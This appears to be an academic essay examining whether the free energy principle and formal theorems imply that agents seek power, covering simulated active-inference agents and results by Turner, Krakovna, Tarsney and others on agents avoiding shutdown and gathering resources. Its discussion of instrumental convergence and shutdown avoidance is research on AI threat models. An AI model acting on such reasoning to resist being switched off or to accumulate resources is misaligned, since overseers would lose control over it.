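In all these replies, the agent leaves the room because of what its model contains. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point by comparing a human being, who doesn't expect to spend long in a dark room, with a bat, which might. Lundh (2026), in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of a textbook that Friston co-wrote, agrees that the objection fails for this reason. Lundh quotes the textbook's statement that creatures behave in "different, sometimes opposite ways" because they have different models.

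The same must be true of power. Suppose an agent can live quietly in a hut or govern a province, and its prior preferences give the hut a probability of 0.9 and the province 0.1. Governing the province is then more surprising, so the agent stays in the hut. If we swap the probabilities, it sets out to govern. As with the bead and the ambitious general, the principle is consistent with both choices and can't explain the difference. An agent that wants to stay in the hut may still need some control, for instance to mend the roof or keep intruders out, but how much it needs depends on the hut and the neighbours.

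The principle could still favour power if it ruled out preferences like the hermit's, but the bead in the laser trap shows that it rules out very little. There we worked out the steady-state density p(x) from the drift. We can also choose the density first and work out a drift that produces it. If we take any smooth density that is nowhere zero and adds up to one, and give the bead a drift of D d(ln p)/dx, the drift and the jolts balance at every point, so the chosen density is a steady state. An experimenter could in principle build a trap in which the bead spends most of its time at the centre, at the far left, or at two separate spots. If a system's preferences are just the states it tends to occupy, almost any preferences are compatible with the principle.

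Persistence does restrict what a living thing can prefer. An animal that sought out lethal states and reached them would not persist for long, and its preferences must also be ones that the world can satisfy often enough. These limits exclude many preferences, but they allow both the hermit's and the governor's, as long as each can survive. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that once an organism, its niche and its initial expectations are defined, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error. That may be so, but those initial expectations can already include a desire for control, or the lack of one.

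In 2012 Friston made the stronger claim that each environment has a single model with the lowest free energy, so that the principle specifies an optimal inhabitant. Clark asked which of the many animals in a wood would be optimal, since all of them survive there for a time. Friston answered that one could rank them by the average surprisal of their sensations, with those that kept it low for longest ranking highest. It is hard to see why such a ranking would favour control. The sensations of a dormant spore in the soil may hardly change for years, whereas a fox in the same wood has to deal with weather, rivals and prey that runs away.

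## Simulated agents in a T-maze and a food grid

Active inference models an animal such as the fox as favouring the plans with the lowest expected free energy. Several groups have programmed simulated agents to follow this rule, so researchers can measure whether such agents gain or give up power.

### Risk and ambiguity

Write π for a plan, *o* for a future observation and *s* for the hidden state of the world behind it. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives the expected free energy of a plan at one future moment as

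G(π) = KL[q(o|π) || p(o)] + E[H(p(o|s))]

The first term, the risk, measures how far the observations that the agent predicts under the plan, q(o|π), are from its prior preferences, p(o). The second term, the ambiguity, averages the entropy of the observations in a given state, H(p(o|s)), over the states that the plan is likely to lead to. E denotes this average. The entropy is high when the agent can't predict what it will observe even if it knows the state. If a plan covers several moments, the agent adds up the scores.

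The animal in the earlier example shivers with a probability of 0.1 in the warm and 0.7 in the cold. Suppose its prior preferences give not shivering a probability of 0.9. If it moves into the sun, where it is sure to be warm, its predictions match its preferences, so the risk is zero and the ambiguity is 0.33 nats. If it stays in the shade, where it is sure to be cold, the risk is 1.03 nats and the ambiguity is 0.61. Adding risk and ambiguity gives a score of 0.33 for the sun and 1.64 for the shade, so the animal moves into the sun, which has the lower score.

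The same quantity can be rearranged:

G(π) = −E[ln p(o)] − information gain

The first term is the average surprisal of the predicted observations, calculated from the agent's preferences. The information gain is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about the hidden state. The animal in the example already knows whether it will be warm, so it has nothing to learn, but an agent that is unsure about its surroundings has a reason to investigate them.

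Neither version of the formula has a term for the number of options a plan leaves open. An agent that follows either version would therefore seek power only as a means of getting preferred observations or information.

### Whether persistence leads to planning

The third step of the argument from persistence to power moves from the present to the future. Defenders of active inference have often argued that if everything about an agent minimises free energy, so does whatever determines its plans. They conclude that the agent can only consistently believe that its plans will minimise free energy in the future.

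Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, object that this doesn't settle which future quantity the agent should minimise. They construct an alternative by applying the formula for variational free energy to a future observation and averaging over the observations a plan might bring. The result, the "free energy of the future", is an upper bound on the expected surprisal, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on the present surprisal. Expected free energy equals this quantity minus the information gain, so it usually lies below the expected surprisal, and an agent that lowers it by seeking information widens the gap between the two.

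Suppose that turning over a card would give an agent 0.69 nats of information. Expected free energy counts this in favour of turning the card. The free energy of the future, as Millidge and colleagues write it out, counts it against, so the agent pursues its preferences while learning as little as it can. This penalty cancels if the preferences apply only to observations and the agent updates its beliefs correctly, in which case the agent is indifferent to the card.

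Millidge and colleagues conclude that the expected free energy includes curiosity "by construction". They don't object to using the expected free energy, but they propose an alternative that also rewards information, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. They leave open which of these quantities, if either, the free energy principle requires. They also acknowledge that a continuous-time theory might provide a connection that their discrete-time analysis lacks.

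Friston and colleagues offered such a connection two years later, when they derived expected free energy for conservative particles. This answers the objection only for particles that have almost no noise and meet some added constraints, and most persisting things don't fit that description.

A newer reply changes the agent's model rather than the theorem. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) keep variational free energy as the only quantity the agent minimises. They add three "epistemic priors" to its model, which make some plans and observations more probable in advance. Minimising variational free energy then means minimising the expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. The result is correct, but they explain that they constructed the priors to produce it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning*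 (2025) also puts the tendency to plan into the agent's priors, describing planning as the result of "placing priors over paths".

One of the three priors favours plans with high entropy over future states, which Nuijten and colleagues interpret as a preference for flexibility. This entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after the agent has fixed its plan, so favouring it is different from seeking power. In the casino example, the prior would reward the 3 bits determined by chance and ignore the 2 bits determined by the gambler's choice. Someone who plans to stake everything on a roulette wheel keeps several futures open in this sense, but doesn't control which one happens.

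In their experiments, the agents' behavior depended strongly on the added priors. The first experiment used a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that revealed which arm. Over 200 runs, agents with the priors always visited the cue and found the reward, while agents without them never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

The second experiment came closer to testing power. A knob with five settings determined how reliably the agent's moves worked. At the top setting they always worked, but at lower ones they could drop the agent into a safe place it could never leave. The safe place was worth 0.33 points. With the knob at the top, the right goal was worth 1 point and the wrong one −1, and a cue showed which was which. Agents that minimised variational free energy without any additions ended up in the safe place in every run, so they gave up all control for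 a small, certain reward. This was sensible for an agent that wasn't going to look at the cue, because a guess between the two goals is worth 0 points on average. Agents with the epistemic priors looked at the cue and reached the right goal every time, with the knob still at the top.

In the third experiment, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on the other side. Agents with the epistemic priors succeeded in 89% of runs, as did agents that had only a correction for planning one action after another. Agents without either succeeded in 4%. The agents therefore didn't need curiosity to acquire the key, which is a modest form of power. They fetched it because they preferred the goal and could plan up to 20 steps ahead.

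If planning and curiosity enter through priors, evolution or a programmer has to supply them, because persistence alone doesn't. The bead and the spore both persist without planning or curiosity.

### Power at the cue and in the trap

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, measure the empowerment of an agent that plans using expected free energy as it moves through a T-maze. Their co-authors include Friston and Daniel Polani, who helped introduce empowerment in 2005. One arm of the maze contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm. The agent makes two moves, and on each it can go left, right, or down to a cue, where an arrow points to the cheese. Once the agent enters an arm, it cannot leave, and it keeps observing the same thing whatever it does.

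| Where the agent is | What its three actions lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left and right both lead to cheese or a shock at even odds, and the cue leads to an arrow | 1 bit |
| At the cue | One action leads to cheese, one to a shock and one to the arrow again | 1.585 bits |
| In either arm | All three lead to the same observation | 0 bits |

At the start, the agent predicts the same results for left and right, so it has only two actions it can tell apart, and log₂ 2 = 1. Once it has seen the arrow, it has three, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585.

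Wilson and colleagues let the agent look only one step ahead, so it chooses the cue for the information rather than as a way of getting to the cheese. Suppose its prior preferences are 0.6 for cheese, 0.1 for a shock and 0.15 for each direction of the arrow. Entering an arm has a risk of 0.71 nats and an ambiguity of 0.69, for a total score of 1.41 (the parts are rounded). The cue has a risk of 1.20 and no ambiguity, so the agent chooses it for its lower score. The arrow's two directions are equally likely, so seeing it gives the agent 1 bit of information, which lowers the cue's score by 0.69 nats. Without that reduction, the cue would score 1.90 and the agent would enter an arm instead.

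A stronger preference for cheese can outweigh the value of information from the cue. With preferences of 0.8 for cheese, 0.1 for a shock and 0.05 for each arrow, an arm scores 1.26 and the cue scores 2.30. The agent chooses the lower score, so it goes straight into an arm, where it is trapped, and its empowerment never rises above 1 bit.

The first agent follows it one move later. Once the agent has seen the arrow, it can learn nothing more by acting, so it chooses by its preferences alone. The cheese has a surprisal of 0.51 nats, the arrow 1.90 and the shock 2.30, so the agent enters the arm with the cheese, and its empowerment drops from the maximum to zero. An agent that maximised its empowerment would have stayed at the cue.

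Wilson and colleagues nevertheless argue that empowerment needn't be a separate goal, because minimising free energy already gives an agent accurate beliefs and leads it to act in ways that preserve its ability to form them. The first move supports this argument, but the second doesn't, because an agent in a trap can't learn anything more.

Wilson and colleagues distinguish *potential* empowerment, which covers everything an agent could do, from *actual* empowerment, which covers only what its preferences would let it do. A footballer with the ball in front of an open goal has a lot of potential empowerment over where the ball goes next, but little actual empowerment, because anyone who wants to score has only one thing to do. Wilson and colleagues base their claim on potential empowerment. They concede that an agent that loves cheese would always have zero actual empowerment, because it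 always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

Their claim is therefore true only in the sense that information increases what the agent *could* do. The agent needed the information to choose which arm to enter, not to have more options, and it gave up the alternatives once it knew.

The increase from 1 to 1.585 bits also depends on how Wilson and colleagues set up the maze. They fixed the agent's beliefs by hand to match the true probabilities, so it didn't have to learn how the maze works, and they designed the observations for the purpose. In a standard version of the task, the agent observes its location, so going left, going right and going to the cue each produce a different observation from the outset. Its empowerment therefore starts at its maximum, and the cue can't increase it. They suggest counting only the observations that an agent has preferences about, such as cheese and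 shocks. This would restore the increase, but an agent's measured power would then depend on its preferences, which the original definition avoids.

Wilson and colleagues treat the three values as levels of agency. They propose that as an AI system's empowerment rises, the people who govern it should rely less on physical constraints and more on shaping preferences. But a single agent goes through all three levels in two moves, so in this maze, at least, the value depends more on the agent's position than on the agent itself.

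### Whether empowerment is a kind of free energy

Kiefer argues that the two quantities are closely related in general. He quotes an earlier claim by Friston and others that empowerment is a special case of active inference, when all plans are equally risky, and sets out to show something similar from the other direction. Kiefer writes the information that plans carry about a final observation, whose largest possible value is the empowerment, as

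I(π; o) = H(π) − H(o|π)

Reversing the signs gives H(o|π) − H(π), which has the form of a free energy, an energy minus an entropy. Kiefer splits H(o|π) into the ambiguity of the final state and the uncertainty about which state that will be. He combines this second uncertainty with H(π) to get the information that plans carry about the final state. An agent that minimised the whole expression would therefore seek clear observations and states it can control.

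The first line of the derivation is wrong. It begins with H(π), but by the equation used earlier for the prisoner and the gambler, it should begin with H(o), as it does in Kiefer's own introduction to the subject. In the T-maze's trap, the agent has three equally likely actions, which have an entropy of 1.585 bits, and the observation that follows is certain. Kiefer's formula therefore gives the agent an empowerment of 1.585 bits, but its actual empowerment is zero, because all three actions lead to the same observation.

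Kiefer also points out that, without preferences, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising the information that observations carry about hidden states. Empowerment is about the information that actions carry about observations. The two are still loosely connected, because exploring often increases both, as it does on the agent's first move. But after the agent has seen the arrow, it has nothing left to learn. An agent without preferences would then be indifferent between staying at the cue, where it has 1.585 bits of empowerment, and entering a trap, where it has none.

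Preferences make the two objectives differ more. In the published version of the paper, *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* (2025), Kiefer says that adding preferences should change an agent's behaviour significantly, because an agent that commits to a goal stops keeping its options open. The agent makes such a commitment when it moves from the cue to the cheese.

### Two food sources and three kinds of agent

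The agent in the T-maze can enter a trap without starving because it doesn't need to eat. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated agents that could starve. The agents live in a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent can store up to 30 units of energy. Every step uses 1 unit, even if the agent stays where it is, and a step that ends on a source with food provides 15. An agent whose energy reaches zero dies and can no longer move.

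In the basic version, a full food source has a 20% chance of emptying at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of filling. An agent can see whether a source is full only while standing on it. After the agent leaves, its estimate of the probability that the source is full drifts back towards 50%.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared three kinds of agent in this world:

- The active inference agent adds up the risk and ambiguity of its future steps, giving less weight to later ones. Its preferences treat all living states alike. Ambiguity draws it towards food, because standing on a source removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty about what it will observe.
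- The empowerment agent looks for positions where a sequence of five actions can carry the most information about what it will observe afterwards. With five actions to choose from, there are 3,125 such sequences. Looking ten steps ahead would mean nearly 10 million, which was too expensive to compute. The sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one source can't take the other into account.
- The path-occupancy agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, which tells it to keep its future paths as varied as possible. In these simulations, only the variety of its actions counts. Choosing evenly among five actions earns it ln 5 = 1.61 nats per step, whereas always doing the same thing earns nothing.

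In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues set out the maximum occupancy principle as an alternative to the idea that agents maximise reward. On their view, an animal eats only so that it can keep moving about.

The active inference agent and the empowerment agent both settled near a single source, while the path-occupancy agent kept travelling between the two. How firmly the active inference agent settled depended on how randomly it chose its actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote controlled this randomness with a single number. If one action scores 1 nat better than another, the agent is 1.6 times as likely to take it when the number is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when the number is 10.

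Between these two settings, the entropy of the agent's position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, roughly equivalent to going from dividing its time evenly among 15 cells to dividing it between 2. Its average life rose from 539 steps to 4,883, and by the end of the range it spent 99.8% of its time on one source.

With the number set to 0.8, the active inference agent and the path-occupancy agent lived for about as long and chose their actions about as randomly as each other, but the contrast between them remained. The path-occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. The active inference agent spent 41% of its time standing on food, compared with 26% for the path-occupancy agent.

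The longest-lived agents used one source and ignored the other, although one would expect them to use both if living longer took more and more control. A source is full half the time, and a step that ends on a full one provides 15 times the energy a step uses, so one source can feed the agent several times over. If the source runs out while the agent is full of energy, the agent starves only if the food stays away for about 30 steps, and the chance of that is less than 1%. A second source would therefore add very little. In this respect the agent resembles the organism in the unchanging broth, and it has no rivals either.

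This doesn't prove that the active inference agent is indifferent to power, because the empowerment agent, which is designed to seek control, behaved in much the same way. Perhaps staying beside a food source is how an agent seeks power in this world, at least if it looks only five steps ahead. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote also expect active inference agents to roam more widely where the uncertainty is spread over many places, whereas in their grid it all concerns the two food sources.

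*Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* (Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz, 2023) had found a similar pattern three years earlier, using a simple grid and the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. Empowerment agents favoured unstable points of balance, presumably because a small push there can lead to very different results. The empowerment and free energy agents both kept to a small range of states and actions, whereas the path-occupancy agents explored and made "dancing-like motions".

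Kiefer objected that the agents in the 2023 comparison could observe everything relevant, so the ambiguity term had no effect. The newer grid meets this objection by hiding the state of the food, and the active inference agent still settled down. However, Moreno-Bote, who helped develop the maximum occupancy principle, designed both comparisons with a colleague.

### Where the aversion to death comes from

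Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave the starved state a prior preference of one in a million, compared with 1 for every living state, so the agents in the grid did not have to learn that starving is bad. The researchers then had to decide how much dying should add to an agent's expected free energy.

A preference of one in a million for being dead implies a penalty of −ln(10⁻⁶) = 13.8 nats for each step spent dead. Each future step counts for 1% less than the one before, so the total penalty for being dead forever is about 1,382 nats. With this penalty, agents whose choices were partly random lived far longer but used a much smaller part of the grid. With no penalty, they rated being nearly dead above being full of energy unless their choices were close to deterministic, probably because living keeps adding ambiguity while being dead adds nothing. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a penalty of 100 because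 the agent then both survived and explored.

The same equations can therefore produce an agent that avoids death or one that prefers it, depending on a number the programmers choose. A stronger aversion to death also gave the agent a smaller territory, the opposite of what we would expect if persisting systems sought power.

The path-occupancy agent seems to need no such number, since it avoids death only because a dead agent has no choices. Kiefer replies that this depends on treating death as a state without variety. When a real animal dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down and entropy increases. An agent that sought only variety should therefore move toward death, unless it already distinguished its own actions from other events. The rules of the grid support Kiefer's point, because they leave a dead agent only one action, staying where it is. If they had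 left it five actions that did nothing, it would have kept earning 1.61 nats per step, and starving would not have reduced its reward.

Even an agent that aims to stay alive may do better without minimising free energy. In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) considers an agent that has to keep receiving certain desired observations, such as a normal body temperature. The usual approach is to minimise free energy, which means maximising a lower bound on the probability of those observations. Moreno-Bote shows that maximising the probability itself solves the original problem better.

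A lower bound can be misleading because it may be closer to the true probability for some plans than for others. Suppose one plan has a 0.9 probability of keeping an animal within its limits and another has a 0.7 probability, but their lower bounds are 0.5 and 0.6. An animal guided by the bound would choose the second plan and die more often. Natural selection would then favour animals that judged their chances more directly, so we can't assume that everything that survives plans by minimising free energy.

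## A maze with an off state and what the power-seeking theorems prove

The simulated agents had preferences and some ability to plan only because programmers supplied them. Another line of research assumes both and asks what such agents have in common. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable AI system would try to survive, keep its goals unchanged and gather resources. For example, a system whose only goal is to produce paperclips would try to survive because it would predict fewer paperclips if someone destroyed it. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), these drives tend to increase an agent's general influence and freedom of action. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, that some means serve most final goals. Both worried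 that AI systems might come into conflict with people, but the reasoning applies to any agent that has goals and pursues them well.

### A choice between off and a junction

A small maze illustrates the later theorems. An agent starts at a fork, where one move switches it off permanently and the other takes it to a junction. From the junction it must enter one of three rooms, which it can never leave. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives for every step it spends there. The off state has a number too, so some reward functions favor being off.

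The agent's patience depends on a discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward that is t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third, and with γ = 0.99 it counts for nine-tenths.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* defines the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for state s, V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent collects starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets just for starting there, which it can't control. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

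Suppose the reward for being off is 0.6 and γ is 0.9. The total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 5.4, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.6 again. The formula therefore returns the reward per step for a permanent state, and for the junction it returns the reward of the best room.

The average depends on how likely each reward function is. Assume every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Off then has a POWER of 1/2, its average reward, and the junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

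The agent should choose off if its reward there is higher than (1 − γ) times the junction's reward plus γ times the best room's. The reward for off is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance of this is

1 − [(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4] = 1/2 − γ/4

If only the next step's reward counts, off is optimal for half of all reward functions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the share is 27.5%, and it falls toward a quarter as γ approaches 1. The single step at the junction then hardly matters, so off is optimal only if it has the highest reward of the four permanent states.

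Most reward functions therefore send a patient agent towards the state with more POWER, but the agent doesn't keep it for long.

| State | Permanent states within reach | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | 4 | 0.80 |
| Junction | 3 | 0.75 |
| Off | 1 | 0.50 |
| Any of the three rooms | 1 | 0.50 |

The agent's POWER falls with every move that takes it somewhere new, and once it is in a room it has no more POWER than it would in the off state. Turner and colleagues count an action as seeking power only in comparison with another action. Going to the junction counts as seeking power because the agent loses less POWER that way than by going to the off state. The agent in the T-maze behaved similarly when it gained empowerment at the cue and then gave it up for the cheese.

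### The two theorems

The fork is one case of a general pattern, which Turner and colleagues describe with two theorems that depend on a symmetry condition. Each state has a list of the plans the agent could follow from there, recording how often each plan visits each state, with later visits counting for less. One state's list *contains a copy* of another's if swapping the labels of some pairs of states in the second list makes every plan on it match one on the first.

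The first theorem is that if one state's list contains a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. The second theorem covers a choice between two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. The agent can reach each part only by taking the action that leads to it. If the plans that begin with one action contain a copy of the plans that begin with the other, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. Both theorems hold at every discount rate.

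"Most" is defined here by shuffling a reward function's numbers among the states in every possible way. For any reward function, the second theorem guarantees that at least as many of these shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. For example, if the rewards for off and the three rooms are 10, 7, 4 and 1 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. A very patient agent chooses off in the six orders where off gets the 10, and goes to the junction in the other 18. Any four different numbers give the same count, so the result doesn't depend on uniform rewards.

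The proof pairs each reward function that makes the agent choose off with one that makes it choose the junction, by swapping off's reward with that of a room. Different reward functions remain different after the same swap, so at least as many reward functions make the agent choose the junction as make it choose off.

The maze doesn't meet the symmetry condition, though. Switching off puts the agent in a permanent state immediately, while an agent at the junction needs one more step to reach one, and relabeling the states doesn't remove that delay. For such cases, Turner and colleagues prove versions of the theorems that depend only on where the agent finally settles. These versions apply in the limit as γ approaches 1, where only the long-run average reward matters.

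When an agent can reach three or more permanent states, ending up in any given one is therefore suboptimal for most reward functions. This is as true of each room as it is of off, since the patient agent ends up in each of the four states for a quarter of reward functions. Off stands out only because choosing it at the fork rules out three alternatives, whereas choosing the junction rules out one.

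The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a POWER of 2/3. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first move is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most goals. POWER measures how well an agent can do on average, whereas counting the reward functions that favor each move ignores how much better that move is.

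### Resources, imperfect agents and training

Other theorems make different assumptions about what the agent controls, how well it chooses or where its goals come from. The earliest is in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), which models a universe divided into regions. The agent spends resources on actions in each region, and its score is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score.

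Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions that returns the resources it uses and produces more, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. They show that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to without lowering its score, as long as its other plans leave enough resources free. If the extra resources would improve the outcome elsewhere, the agent takes them. It leaves a region alone only if it cares about that region's state or has nothing to gain there.

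The result depends on the assumption that resources never do harm, because an agent can always leave them unused. A bacterium's flagella, which take energy to build and run, don't fit that assumption. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

Turner and colleagues assumed instead that agents choose optimally, which can make POWER misleading. A person buying a lottery ticket has the POWER to win the jackpot because some choice of ticket would win it, but nobody would normally call that power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, drops this assumption. Its example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three possible endings. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There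 are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death has the highest value in two of them, and a fruit does in the other four.

Turner and Tadepalli then prove that a way of making decisions shows the same tendency if it is *retargetable*. This means that for every set of values that makes it choose death, there are n ways to rearrange the values that make it choose a fruit, and all the rearranged sets are different. At least n times as many sets of values then lead to a fruit as to death. In Pac-Man n is 2. In the maze it is 3, which gives the ratio of three to one without assuming that the agent is optimal.

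Some retargetable agents are very simple. One that picks an ending at random survives in two-thirds of games because two of the three endings require survival. It "seeks" power only in the sense that woodlice seek the dark, without aiming for it. An agent that always goes left, whatever its values, isn't retargetable.

An agent also has to be competent enough to reach the alternatives. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which some learning algorithms never get out of the first room. Changing the rewards outside that room has no effect on such an algorithm, because it never encounters them. An algorithm that explores better would go out to collect a sword if swords became more valuable than keys. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable learning algorithms to be more retargetable, but present this as speculation.

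An agent's goals may also depend on its training, which does not assign them at random. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers all the reward functions that would make a trained agent's behaviour optimal in the states it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent could have learned to pursue either the coin or the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

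The rewards of states the agent never visited don't affect this fit, so we can shuffle them freely. Suppose the agent now faces a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to any of n states, each of which it can keep revisiting. Krakovna and Kramar prove that, if the agent is patient enough, going on is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions that fit its training. That fraction is 75% for three states and 99% for 99 states.

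Their stated assumptions include that the agent learns a goal at all, that every goal that fits is equally likely, and that the new situation never leads back to familiar states. They also assume that rewards are never negative. This matters because their shutdown state gives its reward only once, whereas the maze's off state gives one at every step. If every reward were between −1 and 0, the agent would lose reward at every step it kept running but at most 1 in total by shutting down, so a patient enough agent would always shut down.

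### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

All these theorems assume a particular kind of goal or environment. Tarsney looks for a result that doesn't depend on rewards adding up over time. In his framework, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome, and the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility. The agent has more power in one position than in another if the first offers a wider set of lotteries.

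Tarsney then imagines a "random agent", whose utilities are drawn from a distribution that treats every outcome alike, rules out no set of preferences, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The table below shows how such an agent chooses between two positions.

| Sense of "more power" | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose it |
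| Interiority | A set that extends beyond the other position's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after we relabel the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after we relabel the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

Tarsney calls a ranking *weakly* convergent if the random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to, and *absolutely* convergent if it is almost certain to.

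A free choice between two train tickets illustrates inclusion. One ticket is valid only for Rome, and the other is valid for either Rome or Paris. Half of random travellers prefer Paris, so they take the flexible ticket. The other half are going to Rome and don't mind which ticket they have. If they toss a coin, three-quarters of all travellers end up with the flexible ticket.

Interiority is more demanding. Suppose an agent faces equal chances of three outcomes, and a resource would let it raise the probability of any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would take at least a small risk to get the resource, but how much risk depends on what it wants. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, the resource raises the agent's expected utility from 1/3 to 1/2, so the agent should accept up to a 1/3 chance of getting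 a worthless outcome instead. If two outcomes are worth 1 and the third 0, expected utility rises only from 2/3 to 3/4, and the agent should accept at most a 1/9 chance.

Permuted inclusion doesn't account for which outcomes an agent can bring about, which makes it less predictive. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down counts as more powerful. But an agent goes down only if it prefers the second outcome to the first, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it is equally likely to go up or down. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because it is useful only to agents who would go down without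 it.

The junction in the maze has more power than off in this sense, because we can swap the labels of off and one of the rooms. Permuted inclusion guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose the junction as off. If ties are rare, counting the four permanent states gives the stronger result that three-quarters of random agents choose the junction.

Survival usually ranks higher still. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so destruction leaves it only one lottery. A surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also choose others. Survival therefore beats destruction by inclusion. Tarsney argues that it typically wins by interiority as well, in which case almost every random agent would choose to survive.

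Tarsney acknowledges that this involves some idealisation, since it treats being alive and idle as equivalent to being dead. The equivalence fails if an agent wants to be gone, or if staying alive uses up something it values. It also fails in the maze, because the agent can't reproduce the off outcome in any room. This is why a quarter of reward functions favour off there, rather than almost none.

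Many other options have no ranking. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can either eliminate one, which leaves a probability of 1/3 for each of the rest, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. If three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0, the agent should eliminate the bad one, because this guarantees it a utility of 1 instead of an expected 5/6. If only one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, it should boost the good one, because this gives it an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

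Which kind of influence a random agent is more likely to choose depends on whether most agents are easy or hard to please. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no ranking of *all* positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose unless we know more about their goals. The hermit who could govern a province faces such a choice, because taking office would open some options but close off a quiet life.

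The results are more informative about agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, it can't do better than absolute power, and coming close is nearly as good. Tarsney thinks the convergence of goals may predict relatively little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and requires large sacrifices.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

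In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow complains that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then of course it helps. But birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense if you give up nothing to have them, and we don't expect superintelligent machines to carry birthday candles. Critics of the free energy principle make a similar complaint.

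This is a fair objection to ranking positions by inclusion, since adding a free option can't make an ideal agent worse off. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative. They show that agents will sometimes give something up for power, as when the resource is worth some risk. They also bring together claims about survival, resources and information that people had made separately. Free information, for example, never narrows an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney adds that Gallow's example defines power in terms of the agent's own ends, which Tarsney's definitions don't refer to.

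The reply answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't settle how much an agent will give up to gain power. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue many ends, but becoming one would take too much time to be worth trying. An agent whose only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, because you would have to wait longer.

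Gallow gives an agent random desires about complete ways the world could be and works out what it would be rational for the agent to do. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act. He finds general biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but no bias towards survival or resources as such.

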